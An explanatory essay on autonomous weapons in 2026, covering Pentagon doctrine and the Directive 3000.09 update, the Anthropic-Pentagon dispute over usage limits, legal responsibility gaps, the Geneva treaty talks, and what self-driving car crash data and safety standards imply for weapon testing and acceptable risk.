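In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish it, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy in June. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as "human on the loop". It also states that the speed of future war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

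These passages come from a chapter on the future and don't authorize any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is a stronger commitment than the one in the directive.

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have said whether it met the deadline. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so the committees may know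 more than the public.

The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update should contain. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use that respects civil liberties. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. The area-search drone could meet that definition if its operator watched a video link and could call off an attack. A drone with no link might also meet it if correcting the software after a bad attack is enough, which the text doesn't rule out. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could signal a major change in policy.

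Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants autonomous weapons in use quickly. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the armed services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the planners intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

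Vincent writes that Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. According to the planners' memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

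The Army has ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems to get them to troops by fiscal year 2028. Two years is a short time to complete both senior reviews and the realistic tests between them, and the independent test office has lost much of its staff. The administration also asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

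Liang describes a defence bill, approved by a Senate committee in June, that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify in more detail what the phrase requires. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of the data missing from combat records.

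The same bill would set up a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority to run its own operational tests. That would speed up testing, but the organization that wants a weapon would also help judge whether it works. The House passed a less detailed defence bill in July, and Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The Senate had still not advanced its version when Congress left for the November elections.

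### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon also disagreed with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

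The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage US systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked several of the government's measures. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered a separate challenge. Neither order settled whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

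Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people see the clause as a response to the Anthropic case.

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier with a veto could use it in the middle of a war. Anthropic can reply that a manufacturer often knows its product's weaknesses best and may refuse to sell it for conditions in which it hasn't proved reliable. A carmaker does this when it limits its driving software to mapped roads. The comparison is imperfect, because the Pentagon could test a model itself and accept the risk. But the directive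 sets no maximum error rate for weapons, so "lawful" is a weaker assurance of reliability than it may seem.

Under OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon, the company's models reportedly will not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control is required. The scope of this limit depends on which other rules require human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires only human judgment.

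### Responsibility under existing law

If the drone mistakes a civilian bulldozer for a tank and kills its driver, the law offers several ways to hold someone responsible, but each has gaps.

A state is responsible for attacks by its armed forces, whether a soldier or software picked the target. A mistaken attack may still be lawful if commanders took feasible precautions and acted reasonably on the information they had, as international humanitarian law requires. If the attack was unlawful, the claim usually belongs to the victim's government rather than the family. In 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

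Individuals can be guilty of war crimes, but these generally require intent, as in a deliberate attack on civilians. Some international courts have also convicted people for recklessness. A commander who released the drone over a crowded town after testers had warned about bulldozers might be guilty on that basis, but one who relied on good test results would not be.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and the commanders failed to prevent or punish them. It fits autonomous weapons poorly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't form criminal intent. It could still apply if a human operator misused an autonomous weapon and the commander did nothing.

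Some duties apply before anyone fires a weapon. The 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but conducts similar legal reviews under its own rules. Such reviews can stop an unlawful weapon early, but states rarely publish them, and a review of one software version is of little use in judging a later one. Some reviews may become quicker. In a memo he signed in September 2026, Hegseth called for lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

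Lawsuits are much less useful against weapons than against cars. The US government generally can't be sued without its consent, and the law that gives consent for many injury claims excludes combat in wartime. Manufacturers have protection too. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
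- the equipment met them
- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't

Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992 because the deaths resulted from combat. A design claim like the one against Tesla in Florida would therefore probably fail in a US court if it concerned a weapon used in war.

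### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that these difficulties are moral as well as legal. He starts from the principle that war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it, and then considers three candidates:

- The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrongly. The more a machine acts on what it has learned, the less they can predict.
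- The commander who sent the weapon can't control which targets it chooses, so blaming him or her for a wrong choice would be unfair.
- The machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Since no one is left to hold responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He had in mind future machines that make real decisions, and the argument is weaker for a drone that matches images to a list of vehicles. A commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for it even without knowing exactly where each shell will land. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that have little autonomy, but thinks it stops being fair as the machine's choices become less predictable.

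Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic made a legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They cited intent, command responsibility and immunity as obstacles, and added that poor victims in distant countries could rarely afford to sue. They concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. The argument doesn't depend on machines making real decisions, so it also applies to the area-search drone.

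The usual reply is that commanders always remain answerable. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a human who decides to use an autonomous weapon is responsible for that decision even if nobody controls the individual attack. The new US targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons agreed on the principle that humans must retain responsibility because it can't be transferred to machines.

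This reply is a strong answer to the claim that autonomous weapons let commanders escape all blame. A commander who uses the weapon in the wrong place, or ignores its test results, has done something wrong that a court can identify. The reply is weaker when everyone was careful, because "answerable" has two meanings. A commander can always be required to explain an attack, and may lose a post over it, but is guilty of a crime only if personally at fault.

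If an army makes 10,000 attacks with a weapon that picks the wrong target in 0.1% of them, it should expect about ten wrong attacks. The army could predict that total almost as well as an insurer predicts crashes, yet possibly nobody would be guilty, because each attack could be made without carelessness. Ordinary weapons also malfunction without anyone being to blame, but this gap in responsibility would matter more if autonomous weapons took over many decisions for which courts can now examine a person's reasons.

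For such cases, law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that a state should have to pay compensation when its autonomous weapon seriously violates the law of war, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the law requires compensation. People who did act intentionally or recklessly would still face criminal trials. German law similarly makes a car's keeper liable for harm the car causes, even if the keeper was not at fault.

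Payment would help victims and give armies a financial reason to buy more accurate weapons. It wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who is concerned with blame rather than money, and a rich state might treat compensation as a routine cost of war. The larger obstacle is political, because the states with the most autonomous weapons would pay the most and nobody can force them to accept the scheme. In Germany, by contrast, legislation and compulsory insurance make vehicle keepers pay.

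### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's parties decided in 2016 to hand the talks to a group of government experts. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group must work by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

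The wording on human control was one of the main disputes. In March 2026 the group's chair circulated a draft that described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition is close to the US one. But the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations considered too weak.

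On 4 September the experts nevertheless agreed on a report with elements for an instrument. Supporters and opponents of a treaty both had to accept the wording, so the report probably didn't settle which standard the area-search drone would have to meet. It also left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

The convention's parties then began their five-yearly review conference on 16 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

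The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend what legal form it should take, which could be a binding protocol. A News quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding agreement is "still open". The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

The mandate is still a step forward because the group can now write an instrument rather than list possible elements of one. But the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

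Russia has been among the firmest opponents of a treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States also maintains that existing law applies, and before the March session it opposed new binding rules. A News reports that Russia and the United States both opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate such rules.

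China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and defined them by five features:

- they are lethal
- no human intervenes at any stage of the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill indiscriminately
- they can learn and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect

A weapon apparently has to meet all five criteria to be banned. The ban would therefore not apply to the area-search drone if its operator could call it off, or to almost any other weapon an army might want to buy. In 2023 the Harvard clinic listed China, the United States, Russia and seven others among the countries that had consistently resisted a binding agreement while investing heavily in the technology.

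Most states support negotiating a treaty. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the review conference, compared with more than 70 that campaigners said were ready to negotiate in March. The convention had 128 parties in 2025. If 95 of them supported a treaty, that would be about three quarters, well over a majority but short of consensus.

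Those states could negotiate elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. States negotiated the treaty banning anti-personnel mines separately too, after talks under the same convention had produced only limited rules. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still discourage use of the weapons, as many people believe the mine ban did with mines, but it would not legally bind three of the countries most likely to build them.

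## Whether evidence from cars carries over to weapons

Companies have to report self-driving car crashes, but armed forces keep most weapon failures secret. Cummings (2026), a former US Navy fighter pilot who now teaches engineering, therefore uses the cars as a stand-in for weapons in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*. She notes that most AI in today's weapons still follows rules that programmers wrote, but armed forces want to add neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. Self-driving cars already depend on neural networks, so she expects weapons that use them to fail in similar ways.

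### Four kinds of crash

Cummings sorts the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four categories.

| Category | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | Another road user does something the car did not predict |
| Missed detections | 10% | The car fails to detect a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
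| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car detects the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for example around a cyclist |

Her main example of an unexpected action is the 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. She writes that the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds before the impact, yet sped up towards the spot. In her view, pattern recognition only approximates reasoning, so the software can't reason about what might happen next and drive defensively.

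Cummings says developers had expected only missed detections and planning mistakes. The two larger categories of error appeared once the cars were on public roads, and she concludes that simulation alone cannot prepare a weapon for use. She overstates what developers failed to expect, since Uber's one-second braking delay in 2018 was already a precaution against false detections.

### Problems with the car evidence

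The 50% figure is an inference. Cummings counts crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind and compares their share with about 30% for human drivers. But that share can rise because the cars avoid other kinds of crashes. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, even though its cars have fewer of them per mile than human drivers do.

*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) offers a better test because it compares rates per mile. It uses California reports from 2014 to early 2020 and recordings from the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. Other vehicles rear-ended moving automated cars 8.4 times per million miles, compared with 6.5 for human drivers in business and industrial areas. That difference could be due to chance. For stopped cars, the rates were 8.9 for automated cars and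 1.8 for human drivers.

About four fifths of the excess therefore came from cars that had already stopped. Goodall concludes that other drivers were probably surprised more by where and when the cars stopped than by how hard they braked. The true share of crashes due to false detections could thus be well below 50%, although some of the stopped cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there.

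The 2023 data are also old. Cruise has since closed, and Waymo has changed its software many times. Another problem is that the data count minor bumps as much as serious crashes.

Cummings's evidence on generative AI, software that produces text or images, is even more out of date. She writes that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, struggles to plan paths on a grid. She also writes that generative AI reaches at best 53% accuracy in spatial reasoning, but that figure comes from a study of programs that turn text into pictures and doesn't measure GPT-4. She lists mathematics as another weakness, but models released in 2026 are far better at it than GPT-4 was. Judging whether a current model could control a weapon would require new tests on the tasks the weapon performs.

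Cummings also says that self-driving cars are a myth, because every company relies on staff who remotely interpret scenes for the cars or drive them. Waymo agrees that its staff give the cars information in unusual scenes. But that help usually comes too late to prevent an imminent crash, so Waymo's cars must avoid crashes mostly because of their software. Cummings goes too far when she says that any claim that AI drives better than humans is false.

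A good safety record achieved with remote help is weak evidence that a machine will be safe without it. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can stop and wait for that help, but a missile can't, and an enemy may jam the radio link of a slower drone.

### Testing or a ban

Cummings charts AI systems by safety-criticality, or how badly a failure could hurt people, and by non-determinism, which is zero for a system that always gives the same output for the same input. A robot vacuum cleaner that wanders at random is unpredictable but harmless. Weapons controlled by generative AI are in the most dangerous corner, with self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft just below them.

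The positions are her own judgement, and determinism is an imperfect measure of danger. A trained image-recognition network usually gives the same answer for the same image, but it may give a different answer for a slightly different one, and no two battlefield images are identical. A predictable system can also be deadly, as when the Patriot's computer followed fixed rules and classified a British Tornado as a missile.

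Cummings opposes a general ban on AI in weapons because the same technology runs smart home devices and plans routes for airliners. She also points to the countries that stayed out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. She wants governments instead to build physical test ranges and agree on detailed test procedures through the United Nations and NATO. Under her proposal, people would certify a weapon before use because they can't supervise it at full speed.

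Her first reason doesn't count against a ban on particular uses. States have banned blinding laser weapons without giving up lasers, and the Red Cross proposal on autonomous weapons concerns targets and effects, regardless of the software. Cummings titled a 2025 paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*, so she presumably accepts some prohibitions. Her point about the mine treaty is stronger, since a ban does not bind states that refuse to join.

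Test ranges may not be enough either. By her own account, the most common failures of self-driving cars emerged in ordinary traffic, among people who weren't taking part in a test. For a weapon, the equivalent setting is war. A range can reproduce only the surprises that testers anticipate, and the Pentagon's independent test office has fewer people to do that work.

### What carries over

| Feature | Does it carry over? | Reason |
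|---|---|---|
| Errors of perception | Yes, as a type of failure | Both machines may use similar sensors and neural networks |
| Situations missing from the tests | Yes | Neither traffic nor combat has a complete list of situations |
| Supervisors who trust the machine too much | Largely | Attention lapses in both jobs, though training and time pressure differ |
| A deliberate opponent | Hardly | Other drivers rarely try to cause a failure, but an enemy will |
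| Intended harm | No | A car should hurt nobody, while a weapon is built to do damage |
| Many repeated trials | No | Fleets drive millions of miles a week, but engagements are few |
| An agreed benchmark | No | Police record human drivers' crashes, but nobody publishes a comparable error rate for soldiers |

Cars are therefore a good guide to which failures to test weapons for, but a poor guide to how common each failure will be. Cummings's shares, for example, may not apply to weapons. Failing to brake for a child is much worse than braking for a shadow, so a car's designers have reason to make it react to weak evidence, which produces more false detections and fewer missed ones. A weapon that attacks on weak evidence kills the wrong people, so its designers should require stronger evidence, and the same recognition software could then produce a very different mix of errors. The share of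 civilians among the objects it flags would also depend on how many real targets were in the area.

### Three categories of risk

A defence system can harm people by working as intended, and failing to use it can harm people too. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, engineers with a background in automated driving, divide the risk into three categories:

- unintended harm caused by the system, such as falling debris or an accidental launch
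- intended harm to an object that poses a threat
- harm from outside threats, which the system is meant to reduce

Their example is a missile battery that protects a city from air attack. They would reduce unintended harm much as a carmaker does. Applying the same rule to intended harm would defeat the battery's purpose, so they leave intended harm to military decisions under the law of armed conflict. The shootdown of the Tornado would count as unintended harm, even though the crew meant to fire, because the aircraft posed no threat.

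The third category requires a comparison with what would happen without the battery. Suppose 100 drones attack, and each one that gets through kills 0.5 people on average. A battery that stops 80 of them prevents 40 deaths. If debris from each interception kills 0.02 people on average, the defence causes 1.6 deaths and so saves a net 38.4 lives.

In a year without an attack, the battery prevents no deaths, but accidents in storage and maintenance might cause 0.05 deaths. On these figures, it saves lives overall if the chance of an attack is above about 0.13% a year (0.05 / 38.4), so the right decision about the same machine can differ between peace and war.

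The method is weakest in estimating the threat. Braun and colleagues concede that outside threats are extremely hard to calculate because they depend on what an adversary will do years from now. The battery may deter an attack, but it may also become a target or encourage an arms race. The method suits defensive systems best, but Braun and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about which weapons are defensive.

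### Who decides what risk is tolerable

Civilian standards base acceptable risk on society's values. An international guide for writing safety standards defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and ties what is tolerable to what society currently accepts. The car standard ISO 26262 similarly requires the "absence of unreasonable risk". Neither definition sets a numerical limit on risk.

Car companies often use "positive risk balance" as their safety criterion, meaning that their cars should be safer than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this as a common approach but notes that no criterion is universally accepted. US regulators don't treat it as sufficient, since they can order a recall over one dangerous pattern, such as passing stopped school buses, even if the fleet's overall record is good.

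Older technologies have numerical risk limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. US road crashes killed about 1 in 9,700 people in 2013. A self-driving car that is only as safe as a human driver would therefore pose a risk close to the maximum Starr would have accepted from nuclear power.

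Khlaaf and West also list the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. The lowest level allows a system to fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. If each engagement counts as one of those times, a weapon that attacks the wrong object in 1% of engagements is on the border between the two lowest levels. Showing an error rate below 0.01%, as the highest level requires, would take about 30,000 engagements without a failure.

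Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and minimize the rest. The higher the remaining risk, the more senior the official who decides whether to accept it. The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

The standard sorts accidents by severity and probability, but its probability bands can be very wide. On its sample scale, an accident is "remote" if its chance of happening over the life of one item is between one in a million and one in a thousand. An army with 10,000 missiles would have about five accidents if the chance per missile were 1 in 2,000, but probably none if it were 1 in 500,000. Both chances are rated "remote", so an official who sees only that word can't tell which to expect.

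The military procedure makes it clearer than the civilian system does who made the decision, but the people at risk, such as civilians who live near a missile battery, have no direct say. The civilian system is less democratic than its definitions suggest, because UL 4600 lets the developer of a driverless car define what "safe" means in its own safety case.

### People hidden by an average

With both cars and weapons, a fall in total deaths can hide a greater risk to some people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine cars that halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. In a country with 40,000 road deaths, 7,000 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 20,000, but pedestrian deaths would rise to 14,000, doubling the danger to people who never chose to ride in the cars.

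A milder version could come from a design choice that seems reasonable. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses a patent for a car that moves away from a large truck in the next lane and toward a small car on the other side. Hitting the small car would probably do less harm overall, but its driver bears slightly more risk so that everyone else bears less. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen along with its other injury crashes, so Koopman and Widen's extreme case hasn't happened at Waymo.

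Koopman and Widen propose that a system should be required to meet several separate limits, only one of which is on its average performance. This would suit weapons well. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 10 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles it encounters, or 0.1%. If 200 of the 10,000 vehicles are ambulances and 8 of the 10 attacks hit ambulances, the error rate for ambulances is 4%. The law of armed conflict gives ambulances special protection, so an army could reasonably set a separate limit for them.

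But each limit needs its own evidence. Showing that the error rate is below 1% for each of ten kinds of vehicle would take ten tests of 299 trials each, with no failures, and someone would have to choose which ten kinds to test.

Braun and colleagues argue that their method doesn't shift risk unfairly, because it weighs a defence system's benefit and unintended harm within the same event. This argument is incomplete because a system can save some people and kill others in the same event, for example when a battery intercepts a missile aimed at a ministry and the debris lands on a block of flats.

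### Lowered thresholds and the cost of delay

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the United States is lowering its safety standards for military AI. They blame AI companies and some AI safety organizations for using fear of an arms race with China to justify fast adoption. They are mainly concerned with foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks.

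In established safety engineering, society first sets a limit on risk, and a safety case then has to show that a system meets it. Part of their complaint is that AI companies now use safety cases to set their own targets. They also say that the companies replace tests of a particular military use with general benchmarks. An aircraft regulator, by contrast, certifies a specific design for specific conditions.

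In one example from press reports on Gaza, an Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, without accounting for phones that were off or children without phones. Testing it against actual head counts should have revealed the problem, however well the software scored on a general benchmark.

Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as the standard for judging AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to rely on an average alone, but a weaker reason to ignore the comparison with people, since an army that doesn't use an autonomous weapon will usually send a person, who also makes mistakes.

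They want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers only to measure it. The history they use as a model doesn't separate these roles so clearly, because Starr was an engineer and proposed limits himself. Still, a limit on a weapon's error rate could be made public without revealing how to defeat the weapon.

People who warn against delay think that caution can also cause deaths. Khlaaf and West quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Hegseth argues more specifically that troops are in danger while they wait for better weapons. Braun and colleagues don't argue for lower standards, but their third category can be used to count that danger.

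In the air defence example, delaying the battery by a year leads to 38.4 more deaths if an attack is certain. An extra year of testing would then be worthwhile if it had, say, a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill more than 384 people. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the same 10% chance would justify the testing even if the fault would kill only four people.

The argument from delay is therefore strong for a defence that works and that a city needs now. It is much weaker for a weapon whose benefits nobody has measured, because an unreliable weapon may not reduce the threat at all. The argument also gives officials who want a weapon a reason to exaggerate the danger. A government can make exceptions for real emergencies without lowering its general standard. The Pentagon, for example, can waive its senior review of an autonomous weapon.
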